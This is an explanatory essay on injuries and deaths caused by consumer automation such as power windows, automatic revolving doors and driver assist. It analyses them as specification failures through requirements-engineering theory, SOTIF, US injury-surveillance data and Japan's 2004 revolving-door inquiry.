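# Physical harms from consumer automation as a record of specification failures

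## Automatic devices, the harms they cause and the records that exist

Consumer automation consists of motor-driven devices that ordinary people use without training: automatic doors, garage doors, power windows and power seats, robot vacuums and mowers, and the driver-assist systems that steer, brake or accelerate a car while its driver supervises. These devices have injured people and, in some cases, killed them. Broken parts caused some of the harm. In other cases the device worked as designed, but near people or in places that its designers had not anticipated.

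Power windows can cause deaths even when the switch, motor and glass all work as designed. In one type of accident, a child left alone in a parked car with the key in the ignition kneels on the door's armrest and leans out of the open window. The window has a rocker switch, which opens it when pressed at one end and closes it when pressed at the other. The child's knee presses the closing end, and the rising glass catches the child's neck. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, described accidents of this type in a 2004 rule in the Federal Register. It put the number of deaths from accidental presses at five in 1998 and about 1.5 a year between 1999 and 2002.

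A *requirement* describes what should be true in the world, such as that a closing window never injures anyone. A switch and a motor cannot detect whether somebody is about to get hurt, so designers write a *specification*, which states what the device must do in terms of things it can detect and control. For the window, it is roughly "raise the glass while the closing end of the switch is down and the key is in the ignition". Meeting the specification secures the requirement only if certain *environment assumptions* about people, surroundings or conditions hold. One assumption was that whoever presses the switch wants the window to close. NHTSA relied on another when it tied power windows to the ignition, reasoning that a key in the ignition normally meant a driver was in or near the car and able to supervise. Both assumptions are usually true, but both can fail when a parent leaves a child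 in the car with the key in the ignition.

A *specification failure* is a harm in which the device did what it was designed to do, but an environment assumption or the requested behaviour itself was wrong. A *malfunction* is a harm in which the device departed from its design because a part broke, wore out or was defective from the factory. If a short circuit had closed the same window with nobody touching the switch, that would have been a malfunction, and better parts might have prevented it. Better parts would not have helped the child on the armrest, but a different design would, such as a switch that closes the window only when someone pulls it up. The distinction is not always clear. A worn-out sensor is a broken part, but if the designers relied on owners to notice the wear, they also made a false assumption about upkeep, one of seven classes into which such assumptions can be sorted.

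An automatic door and a car that keeps its own lane have little engineering in common, but in both cases a powered part or the whole machine moves among untrained people, with no professional operator in charge. A factory press usually has a guard around it and a worker who has learned how it operates. Toddlers, people with walking frames, and dogs all pass through automatic doors. The driver of a car with driver assist holds a licence, but has seldom been taught to supervise a machine that drives. Battery fires and electric shocks from the same products are a different subject, because the movement doesn't cause them.

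### Who writes the records, and why

No agency keeps a register of specification failures. Different bodies compile the evidence in several kinds of record, for their own purposes and with their own criteria for which events to include. Few of these records give an *exposure* figure, the number of devices, hours or uses over which the harms occurred. Without one, injury counts cannot be converted into rates or used to show whether one device is more dangerous than another.

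| Kind of record | Who files it | What triggers it | Exposure figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official accident inquiry | A government body, or a committee it appoints | Usually a death that draws public attention | Rarely; sometimes a count of similar devices |
| Hospital-based injury surveillance | Hospital staff and coders, for a public agency | An emergency visit connected with a product | Residents of the country, not devices or uses |
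| Recall filing | The maker or importer | A finding that a product has a safety defect or breaks a standard | Units sold, not hours or uses |
| Defect investigation | The regulator | Complaints, petitions or field reports that suggest a pattern | Usually the number of vehicles or units |
| Mandatory crash report | The maker or operator | A crash that meets the terms of a legal order, such as the US order on driver-assist systems | None in the report itself |
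| Medical or press case report | A doctor or a journalist | An unusual or newsworthy injury | None |
| Incident monitor | Editors or software, working mostly from news stories | Publication of a story, or a reader's submission | None |

Official inquiries and defect investigations provide the most detail. Investigators can take the machine apart, obtain test data and ask the designers what they had expected people to do, which is often the only way to tell a specification failure from a malfunction. But they study few events, and they choose them because somebody died or complaints had accumulated. Case reports and incident monitors favour novel events, so they are more likely to include a robot vacuum catching a sleeping person's hair than another bruise from a garage door. The records also overlap. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees most household goods, learns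 of harms from news outlets, death certificates, consumer complaints and medical facilities. One death may therefore appear in a newspaper, a monitor and an agency file, and anyone who combines these records without checking for duplicates will count it three times.

A recall begins with a judgment about a product, so recall filings should not be read as injury counts. In US vehicle law, the maker sends NHTSA a Part 573 report, which sets out the defect, its history, the number of vehicles and the remedy. For household goods, the process starts with the duty to report hazards under Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements recalls and recent enforcement actions* covers. Neither process requires an injury. CPSC's *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) covers about 3,660 vacuum cleaners whose batteries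 can overheat. The firm had two reports of batteries overheating or not charging, plus 65 more worldwide, and no reports of injuries. The number of units recalled reflects how many products share a part and doesn't measure how many people were hurt.

Recall lists probably over-represent malfunctions, because harmful parts that work as designed are harder to recall. Before the 2004 rule, for example, the federal standard for power windows did not regulate the switches inside the car. A car with exposed rocker switches complied with the standard, so deaths involving those switches were not grounds for a noncompliance recall. NHTSA could still have called the switch a defect, but that would have been a harder case to make.

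Near misses are hardly recorded anywhere, mostly because, as the table's third column shows, a record usually begins with an injury, a crash, a defect finding or a news story. A parent who pulls a child's arm out of a closing window in time has no reason to go to hospital and no duty to tell anyone. If a device automatically reverses when it meets an obstruction, the owner may not even notice the near miss. Some recall notices do include complaints without injury, such as Rowenta's 67 reports, but only for products that somebody already suspects. The missing records are a serious loss for specification failures in particular, because a false assumption presumably produces many harmless surprises for each injury, and those surprises could give warning without anyone being hurt.

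### How hospital cases become a national estimate

Hospital surveillance is the only record in the table designed to give a national total. The United States uses the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, or NEISS. CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* describes how a sample of hospitals reports every emergency visit associated with a consumer product, and how the agency uses these cases to estimate the total for the whole country.

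The sample is random within groups. CPSC takes hospitals that have an emergency department and at least six beds, sorts them by location and by the size of that department, keeps a separate group for children's hospitals, and draws from each. Every case then carries a statistical weight, roughly the number of similar cases across the country for which it stands. The national estimate is the sum of the weights:

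estimate = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where n is the number of cases that the sampled hospitals reported. Since a different draw of hospitals would have given a different sum, the agency also publishes a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard error divided by the estimate. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × estimate × CV.

In 2024, 77 of the 100 hospitals in CPSC's sample reported data. They recorded 822 cases involving elevators and other lifts, which represent an estimated 31,938 injuries after weighting, or about 39 per case. The coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.18, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20,700 to 43,200. The estimate for doors and panels not made of glass is much more precise, with 7,372 cases representing 296,682 injuries and a CV of 0.08. Because weights differ between hospitals, the number of injuries per case varies by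 product, and nursery equipment averages only about 29. This variation is one reason the agency warns against comparing raw case counts.

The method can't reliably estimate rare harms. CPSC's online query tool returns no estimate when the result is below 1,200 injuries, when it rests on fewer than 20 cases, or when the coefficient of variation exceeds 33%. At 39 injuries per case, 1,200 injuries correspond to about 31 cases in the sample. A new type of home robot could send a thousand people a year to emergency departments and still have no published estimate. A hazard that kills one or two children a year, as the window switches did, is far too rare for the method to measure.

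Records of common harms have a different problem, because they are categorized by product rather than by mechanism. The annual summary has no row for automatic doors or robot vacuums. An analyst can look for such cases by searching the short free-text narrative attached to each one, which CPSC lengthened from 142 to 400 characters in 2019. The agency gives the example of searching for people hurt on a bicycle while eating, since eating has no product code. The search works only if hospital staff recorded the relevant detail, and a nurse treating a crushed finger has little reason to note whether the door had a motor, let alone what its sensor was meant to detect.

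Even a well-described case shows only that a product was associated with an injury, not that it caused it. Schroeder (2026), in *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States*, estimated 15.07 million emergency-department injuries for 2024, and 38.8 million when a cost model added people treated in clinics, doctors' offices and other places. Schroeder cautions that the products did not necessarily cause these injuries. Stairs, ramps, landings and floors account for a fifth of them. The rates are per resident. Children under five have door injuries at about 2.4 times the rate of the whole population, but the data do not include how often they pass through doors or how many of the doors were automatic. Coders may also list up to three products for one injury, so adding the product groups together can count the same injury more than once.

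Deaths must be calculated separately, using death certificates, because many victims never reach an emergency department. Schroeder calculated about 59,900 product-related deaths for 2023, 70% of them from falls. Only about 70 deaths were in the "caught in" category, the closest match to a person trapped by a moving part, and that category covers every product under the agency's jurisdiction.

A follow-up, such as a call to the family or an inspection of the machine, would settle whether a device worked as designed. According to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026), CPSC follows up on fewer than 1% of NEISS cases. NEISS data can therefore show that a class of product is present at many injuries, and who gets hurt, but researchers can almost never use the data to separate specification failures from malfunctions.

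### The American data system in 2026

As part of an ongoing rebuild of NEISS, CPSC based its 2024 estimates on a new set of hospitals, its first new sample since 1997, and recalculated earlier years to match. The adjustment affects apparent trends. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* reports an 18.2% increase in 2024, whereas Schroeder's recalculated series, which counts all medically treated injuries, rose 7.6%. The measures differ, but the change of hospitals probably accounts for much of the gap.

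A larger change, to a system called NEISS-R, is due by the beginning of 2027. CPSC (2026) announced it in July and described the existing system as a 1972 design that relies on manual coding at roughly 70 hospitals and has no hospitals in 14 states. Under NEISS-R, a contractor, KONZA Health, will screen electronic health records from 100 hospitals in all 50 states and pass the product-related data to CPSC, which will analyse it with the help of AI. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) reports that the number of records is expected to grow from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million. If all of those concern product injuries, each record would represent seven or eight injuries instead of nearly forty, and fewer rare harms would fall below the publication threshold. Whether automatic devices also become easier to identify depends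 on what clinicians type, which a larger number of records does not change.

Hospitals, privacy scholars and consumer groups object to a contractor handling identifiable records, and in the autumn four Democratic lawmakers asked CPSC to pause the plan. The agency no longer claims that hospitals must take part, and it has not published how many have agreed. If many refuse, the voluntary sample would be larger than the old one but not necessarily more representative. CPSC's inspector general wrote in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) that it had not yet had the opportunity to audit the new data and AI tools.

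President Trump fired three of the commission's members in May 2025, and the agency later lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act as a body. It regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). An appeals court also upheld the firings in September, and a judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

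None of this rebuilding will improve the count for cars, which are outside CPSC's jurisdiction. In 2000 CPSC extended NEISS to all injuries on behalf of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but under NEISS-R the contractor will not pass on data about fractures from motor-vehicle injuries, for example, according to Route Fifty. CPSC's remit covers a child's hand caught in a garage door but not one caught in a car's power window, though the accidents are much the same.

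## Theory: how a device that meets its specification can still injure someone

The terms "requirement", "specification" and "environment assumption" come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with stating what a system is for. The computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how the three relate in the 1990s. They were concerned with specification failures, which Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) attributes to mistakes in working out the requirements, not to faulty hardware or programming.

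### Requirements, specifications and the facts between them

Jackson and Zave separate the machine (the computer and its program) from the environment (the part of the world where people will feel the machine's effects). They place requirements entirely in the environment. But the machine can act on the environment only through events and states that the two share. A power window's controller shares the switch signal, the motor current and the direction of the motor with its environment, but not the contact between the glass and a child's neck.

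A requirement therefore has to be translated into a specification before anyone can build to it. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), Jackson and Zave set three conditions for a specification. It must mention only things that the machine shares with the environment, constrain only things that the machine directly controls, and refer only to the past and present. "Never injure anyone" breaks all three, because the controller can't detect an injury, doesn't control where a child puts her neck, and would have to know what is about to happen.

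Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of payments. The machine can't make visitors pay or detect when they enter, but it can detect when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Locking it enforces the requirement only if nobody can push a locked barrier and nobody can enter without pushing it. If a visitor jumped over, the second condition would be false, and the zoo would lose money with no fault in the software.

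The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to get in. No machine can guarantee that, because a police cordon or the rest of the queue might block the way. Jackson and Zave settle for a weaker requirement, that the machine itself does not prevent entry. Safety requirements often have to be weakened in the same way, and when designers replace "never injures anyone" with "never squeezes harder than a set limit", they may leave out some of the ways a device can injure people.

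The whole argument fits on one line:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the environment assumptions (Jackson writes E), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from D and S alone. If D is false, the inference is still valid but no longer guarantees R. R may hold by luck, or somebody may get hurt even though the device meets S. Testing the device against S will not expose the problem, because the device will pass.

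### An obstruction sensor worked through

One example is a power window that detects obstructions by measuring motor current, which rises when the glass meets resistance. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- R: the closing glass never injures anyone.
- S: while the glass is closing, if the current exceeds a set threshold, reverse the motor within 0.03 seconds.
- D₁: any body part in the gap pushes the current over the threshold by the time the squeezing force reaches 60 newtons.
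- D₂: the glass moves at no more than 100 millimetres a second, backs away as soon as the motor reverses, and meets nothing that resists by more than 10 newtons for each millimetre of squeeze.
- D₃: a brief squeeze of less than 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram sack, injures nobody.

Suppose a hand is in the gap. By D₁, the current crosses the threshold at 60 newtons or less. By S, the motor reverses within 0.03 seconds, in which time the glass travels at most another 3 millimetres. By D₂, that adds at most 30 newtons:

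peak force = 60 + (10 × 100 × 0.03) = 90 newtons

This is below 100 newtons, so by D₃ the hand is unhurt, and R follows.

The glass can injure someone in each of the following cases, even though the controller meets S to the millisecond. If the glass meets a bony knuckle that resists by 20 newtons per millimetre, the peak force becomes 120 newtons, and D₃ no longer rules out injury. If the glass catches a scarf, the scarf can tighten around its wearer's neck without loading the motor enough to cross the threshold, so D₁ fails. If the glass closes on the neck of a baby, which can't tolerate a squeeze that an adult's wrist can, D₃ itself is false.

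Lowering the threshold would help with the knuckle, but a stiff rubber seal on a cold morning also raises the current, so the window could keep reversing with nothing in its way and annoy its owner. The designer therefore chooses the threshold partly on another assumption, about how stiff the seals will get.

Motor current is a stand-in for what the designer wants to detect, a body in the gap. Jackson gives a much more serious example. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. The light was correctly showing whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the position of the valve itself.

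Sometimes no specification is adequate. In the rocker switch accident, a child's knee and a driver's finger send the same signal, so the controller cannot tell them apart. Jackson and Zave make the same point about the turnstile, which could not distinguish coins from pushes if both produced identical signals. Jackson's example is a lift that should cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts cannot detect who pressed which button, so meeting this requirement takes different equipment rather than better software.

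Jackson also warns that D has to describe the world as it will be after the machine arrives, and that the machine may change people's habits in ways that are hard to predict. This matters a great deal for products in homes. Someone who has learned that a lift door always reopens may start using an arm to stop it, and may then try the same with one that doesn't reopen.

### How the car industry's standard treats the same gap

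In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, including software faults. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from *functional insufficiencies*.

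A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) has examples of both. A specification is insufficient if it is incomplete about the distance a cruise-control system should keep from the car ahead, and the car follows too closely. It is also insufficient if an automated driving system can't handle an uncommon motorway sign because nobody included that sign. A radar's limited range, or a limit on how far the steering can turn the wheels, is a performance insufficiency even though neither part is broken.

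An insufficiency may do no harm for years until a *triggering condition* activates it. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists unusual road users, weather, glare and electromagnetic interference as triggering conditions. In Jackson and Zave's terms, a triggering condition is usually a situation in which part of D is false. The approach suits components that learn from data, because a trained detector can miss a pedestrian without containing a bug. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 does not adequately cover such AI components, whereas ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

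ISO 21448 is less strict than Jackson and Zave's formula, D, S ⊢ R, in that it rules out only unreasonable risk. A maker may know of a triggering condition, judge the remaining risk acceptable and sell the car. But the standard also requires makers to try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet thought of, while the formula covers only the assumptions that have been written down. The standard puts reasonably foreseeable misuse in a separate category, whereas the formula would include it in D as another fact about how people behave.

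*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) traces the standard's definitions clause by clause and finds them circular. The standard describes hazardous behaviour as the result of a triggering condition activating a functional insufficiency, but it defines both of those terms by reference to hazardous behaviour. To classify a crash, an investigator therefore needs R, an independent statement of what the car should have done.

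### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, looks beyond the device to the organisations around it. In a paper on software-related spacecraft accidents for the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets*, Leveson asks why people made the design errors. For the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the answers include flawed decisions, poor reporting of problems, a failure to analyse trends and an ineffective safety programme. Leveson also complains that in several accident reports, investigators implicated the software but never examined how it was developed.

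Leveson's general theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Regulators control makers, managers control designers, and users control devices, each relying on a picture of how the thing they control behaves. Accidents happen when this control doesn't keep behaviour within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works. An analysis of the power window in terms of D, S and R would end with the false assumption about who presses the switch and why. An analyst using STAMP would also ask who learned of the deaths, whether the news reached the people who chose the switches, and why the federal standard didn't cover switches.

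Those questions are better for preventing the next accident, but answering them requires interviews and internal documents, which an official inquiry can obtain and a recall filing or newspaper story usually lacks. Sorting cases by the false assumption is more practical when there are many of them and each is described in little detail.

### Seven kinds of assumption

The seven classes in the table are a working scheme for devices that move among untrained people. They are not an established standard, and no agency codes its cases this way.

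| Class | What the design takes for granted | How it can prove false |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who or what is near the device | A door timed for brisk adults serves a care home, where people cross with walking frames |
| Behaviour | What those people do | A child kneels on a window switch |
| Perception | What the sensor detects | A motion sensor loses track of a person who stands still in the doorway |
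| Response | That the device stops soon enough and gently enough | A heavy door detects an arm but takes several centimetres to stop |
| State | The power supply, the operating mode and the absence of an emergency | An electric latch has no power after a crash |
| Upkeep | Settings, maintenance and software after the sale | An installer turns down a sensor because the door keeps opening for passers-by |
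| Objective | That the requested behaviour was acceptable | Tesla designed driver-assist software to roll slowly through some stop signs, and recalled it in 2022 |

In the obstruction-sensor example, D₁ is an assumption about perception, D₂ about response and D₃ about population. An error in the objective is different because the maker has specified the wrong goal, so the device can do harm even when every assumption about its surroundings is true.

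Some neighbouring classes are easy to confuse. A false assumption concerned population if the person the designers expected would have been safe doing the same thing in the victim's place; otherwise, it concerned behaviour. A failure belongs under response if the controller registered the obstruction in time for a prompt and gentle stop to have prevented the injury, and under perception if it did not. State covers temporary conditions, such as a power cut, while a setting that somebody changed and left that way belongs under upkeep.

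### What root-cause studies have counted

Several studies separate requirements errors from other faults, but they cover spacecraft, aircraft and industrial equipment, not consumer goods. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published an early one in 1993, covering 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study, explains that Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. In about half the errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the right function but performed it wrongly, mainly because somebody had misunderstood the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising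 requirements involved missing requirements. Errors with no bearing on safety more often began later, in the design phase. Engineers found all 209 errors during testing, so the study does not cover accidents.

In a later study, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) read 463 reports of anomalies from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, and nearly 200 reports of critical anomalies from seven spacecraft already launched. For each anomaly, they recorded when it occurred, what condition triggered it, what the engineers fixed and how. In testing, engineers fixed the flight software in 218 cases, of which 46 (21%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. In flight, they fixed it in 44 cases, of which 11 (25%) did. Seven of those 11 arose from an unusual event, such as a burst of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft, and the other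 four from hardware that had failed or degraded.

Lutz and Mikulski also found 64 test reports that engineers had closed without fixing anything. In 26 of them, the software had behaved correctly but surprised the tester, and the same confusion could recur in flight. The researchers recommend treating such surprises as warnings that users may later be confused too.

The 2003 edition of *Out of control*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), repeats the 1995 first edition's analysis of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The share caused by later changes is a reason to treat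 upkeep as a separate class.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers the longest period, with 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Prokop's teams at NASA judged that extra code could have averted 22 of the incidents (40%), a category that includes missing requirements and unexpected inputs. Only 10 (18%) were ordinary programming errors. Prokop remarks that one could argue the software performed exactly as programmed in every case.

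These percentages measure different things, and none comes from a random sample. HSE chose case studies to show that the incidents were preventable, and Prokop could include only incidents with credible documentation. The percentages still suggest that missing or mistaken requirements are a common cause of incidents, even where highly trained engineers have large budgets. The share for household devices could be higher, since toddlers are less predictable than trained operators, or lower, since cheap parts break more often.

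### Objections to the scheme

A scheme that can describe every harm as a false assumption explains nothing. After any accident, anyone can name a false assumption that the designers must have made, such as that no child would put a head where one got stuck, or that a bolt that snapped would hold.

A snapped bolt is a malfunction, so that case is easier. The case of the child's head should count as a specification failure only if evidence from before the accident shows that the design depended on the assumption. That evidence could be a test procedure that uses only adult-sized dummies, a sensor aimed above a toddler's height, or a line in the manual. Without it, the case stays unclassified. This requirement will exclude some real specification failures, particularly among cases taken from press reports, but that is better than a category with no limits.

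Prokop's teams also asked of each incident whether people could have known of the problem beforehand with reasonable effort. They answered no for nine of the 55. All nine are among the 22 that more code could have averted, which leaves 13 in which the gap was reasonably knowable. The question is useful, but the answers depend heavily on who gives them. For example, the nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the software responded to faulty sensor input. That judgment is hard to accept, because every aircraft designer knows that sensors fail.

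A more practical difficulty is that one case can fit several classes. The automatic revolving door that killed a six-year-old boy in Tokyo in 2004, for instance, raises questions of population, perception and response. If each case had to go into one class, the totals would depend on the coder's taste. Recording every class that fits is more honest, although the class totals will then add up to more than the number of cases. Where a single main class is needed, Lutz and Mikulski's method suggests choosing it by the fix, since what the engineers changed is recorded. Makers sometimes choose the cheapest fix instead of the one closest to the cause, so classifying by fix is a convention and does not establish the cause.

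The last objection is moral. Some makers knew an assumption was false and sold the product anyway, and calling this a false assumption makes their decision sound like an oversight. But D is a premise in the argument for safety, and the argument depends on it whether or not anyone believes it. If S secures R only when nobody leans on the switch, and people do lean on it, then the product is unsafe, and a maker who knows this has no excuse. The scheme should record the false premise in one column and what the maker knew in another. Leveson's questions about how organisations report problems and make decisions belong in the second column.

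Warnings deserve suspicion because a maker who knows of a hazard can print an instruction to avoid it, then treat the product as safe by assuming that everyone reads and obeys the instruction. In several of the critical anomalies that Lutz and Mikulski studied, even spacecraft operators had failed to follow procedures. Lutz and Mikulski call it overly optimistic to rely on users to avoid a scenario when the consequences of error are severe.

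### A rule for coding a case

1. Establish whether the device departed from its design. If it did, code a malfunction, unless the design relied on somebody to notice or repair the fault, in which case code upkeep. If the record doesn't settle the question, code the case as undetermined.
2. Write the false assumption as a single sentence, and name the evidence from before the harm that the design depended on it. With no such evidence, leave the case unclassified.
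3. Imagine that the assumption had been true and everything else the same. If the person would still have been hurt, discard it and try another. If the harm would have happened with every assumption true, because the device was doing what its maker wanted, code objective; here the evidence for step 2 is the maker's own description of the behaviour.
4. Record every class that passes. Take as the main class the one that the remedy addressed, and leave the main class blank if there was no remedy.
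5. Record separately whether the problem was unknowable, knowable or known to the maker at the time of sale, with the date of the earliest evidence.

The accident with the child on the armrest was not a malfunction, and two assumptions could explain it. The first, about behaviour, is that whoever presses the switch wants the window to close. The switch's design is evidence of this assumption, since any sufficient pressure closes the window. The second, about population, is NHTSA's assumption that a key in the ignition means a driver is nearby. The failure belongs mainly in the behaviour class because the 2004 rule changed the switches. The deaths that NHTSA counted go back to 1998, so the hazard was at least knowable for cars sold after that year. Establishing whether a particular maker knew of it would require that maker's own files.

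## An official inquiry: automatic revolving doors in Japan

On the morning of 26 March 2004, an automatic revolving door at the main entrance of Mori Tower in Tokyo trapped the head of a six-year-old boy and killed him. The tower is the main building of Roppongi Hills, an office and shopping complex that had opened the year before. A week later, the industry and construction ministries set up a study committee of engineers, door makers, building owners and representatives of older people, disabled people and children. By the end of June, the ministries had a census of Japan's large revolving doors, a list of accidents going back to 1992, and a safety guideline.

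The committee's report, *自動回転ドアの事故防止対策について* (2004), covers automatic revolving doors at least 3 metres across. Two to four wings turn inside a drum that is open on both sides, and people walk through between them. One of the two openings is always blocked, so wind can't blow straight through. This helps keep hospital waiting rooms warm in cold regions, and it helps in tall buildings, where rising air can make ordinary doors stick or slam. Owners installed 92 of these doors in 2002.

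The most dangerous place is the fixed post at the side of the entrance. As a wing comes round, the gap between its outer edge and the post narrows to a few centimetres, and the wing squeezes anyone still in the gap.

### The death at Mori Tower

The door was 4.8 metres across. According to the papers for the committee's first meeting, *第１回 自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関する検討会の開催について* (2004), it had photoelectric sensors, which detect a person at a distance, and contact sensors, which respond to touch. Other devices protected people's heels and kept the wings from hitting people from behind.

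The Japan Times reported, citing police sources, that the ceiling sensor's setting had been raised so that it responded only to objects at least 135 cm tall. The boy was 117 cm tall, so the sensor probably never detected him. Most children under nine are shorter than 135 cm. Whoever chose the setting presumably wanted to reduce unnecessary stops.

The contact sensors did not depend on height, but they could not have saved him either, because the edge of the wing travelled roughly 25 cm after a sensor fired, more than the width of a child's head. The death can be explained without any broken part. The false assumptions concerned perception (the ceiling sensor would detect whoever was in the gap), response (the door would stop in time) and upkeep (the setting would stay safe after installation).

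Three weeks earlier, a revolving door at Cologne Bonn Airport had killed a 20-month-old boy in the same way. That case is harder to classify. The papers for the committee's second meeting, *第２回 自動回転ドアの事故防止対策に関する検討会の資料について* (2004), summarise the findings of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. Its experts found a malfunction, a defective infrared unit, but also faults of design or adjustment: the door had no emergency switch, lacked a sensor that should have stopped it, turned too fast and took too long to stop.

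Both doors had hurt people before. The one in Cologne had been involved in 14 accidents since 2000, and in 2002 it had broken a 19-month-old girl's arm. At Roppongi Hills, the ministries counted 32 earlier accidents with revolving doors, including manual ones, and ambulances had taken ten people away. In December 2003 a door there had trapped another six-year-old. At least the people who received the accident reports, then, knew of the hazard before the boy died. In 2005 a Tokyo court convicted managers from the building's owner and the door's maker of professional negligence and gave them suspended sentences.

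### How far a door travels before it stops

The stopping distance has two parts. During a delay *t*, while the sensor and controller respond, the edge of the wing keeps moving at its full speed *v* and covers *v × t*. Then the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, and it covers another *v² / 2a*:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

The outer edge of a wing in a door 4.8 metres across travels 15.1 metres per turn. At 3 turns a minute, a common setting at the time, it moves at about 0.75 metres a second. Assuming a delay of a tenth of a second, the edge travels 7.5 cm before the brakes act. If the total stopping distance is 25 cm, the remaining 17.5 cm imply a deceleration of about 1.6 metres per second squared, roughly a fifth of a car's in an emergency stop.

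The contact sensors were of little use because they fired too late for the door to stop. A six-year-old's head is about 15 cm wide. A contact sensor fires when the gap has narrowed to that width, and the door's edge then travels another 25 cm before stopping. Only a sensor that detected the boy earlier could have prevented the injury, but the ceiling sensor's setting excluded him from detection.

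A stopping distance of 25 cm was not unusual. The 1996 British standard allowed a door of this size to take 24 cm to stop. To compensate, it required a sensor at the post to become active while the wing was still 50 cm away, which would leave a gap of 26 cm when the wing stopped. This is safe as long as the sensor detects everyone who might be there.

Stronger brakes would shorten the stopping distance, but people in the other compartments are still walking when the door stops and can walk into the wing in front of them. A member raised this problem at the committee's first meeting, according to the published minutes. Lowering the speed avoids it, and braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. With the same delay and brakes, halving the speed would cut the stopping distance from 25 cm to about 8 cm.

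### What the ministries counted

In April 2004 the construction ministry asked every prefecture to check the large revolving doors in its area and to ask the owners about past accidents. Makers had listed 484 doors. The prefectures corrected the list by removing errors, doors that had been dismantled and doors not in use, which left 466 doors in 294 properties.

The owners reported 264 accidents. The committee classed 22 as serious, meaning that the victim needed at least a month of treatment. Another 109 caused minor injuries, 98 caused none, and the outcome of 35 was unknown. The 98 accidents without injury are valuable because hardly any other kind of record includes such accidents.

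| What happened | All accidents | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The door trapped a person or drew in a hand or foot | 155 | 3 |
| The person and the door collided, often causing a fall | 74 | 13 |
| The person fell without a collision | 17 | 4 |
| Other or unknown | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 264 | 22 |

Trapping was the most common type of accident but caused only three of the 22 serious injuries. Fifteen involved a fall, usually after a wing had hit somebody from behind. Taken alone, the death at Mori Tower would suggest that crushing was the main danger. But the tables have no category for deaths, so they leave out the boy who died there. An engineer who used only the tables would conclude that falls mattered most and might neglect crushing.

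The accidents show a similar split by age. The owners gave an age group for 179 victims, of whom 98 were under ten and 34 were 70 or over. Children had more accidents, but older people were hurt much more seriously. A push that makes a child stumble can break an 80-year-old's hip. In the committee's table of serious cases, 17 of the 22 victims were 70 or over and four were under ten.

The report says the government had set no standards for these doors partly because no serious accident had happened. Yet the report's own table of serious cases begins in 1992, with a two-year-old girl whose foot was cracked under a door at a racecourse museum. Each owner knew about the accidents in its own building, but nobody had compiled them. At the first meeting, one member said that designers had not been told about them. The best argument for a census is probably that it can show a pattern in existing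 records that no single maker, owner or architect had seen together.

### Accidents per door

Counting the doors as well as the accidents allows a comparison that hospital data cannot provide. The ministries also asked about other doors in the same 294 properties:

| Type of door | Doors | Accidents | Accidents per door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large automatic revolving | 466 | 264 | 0.57 |
| Small automatic revolving | 47 | 25 | 0.53 |
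| Manual revolving | 61 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Automatic sliding | 5,239 | 33 | 0.01 |

Large automatic revolving doors had about 90 times as many accidents per door as sliding doors. Manual revolving doors have no motor, but their accident rate was more than half that of the large automatic ones. Much of the danger may therefore come from the revolving shape, although 20 accidents are too few to be sure.

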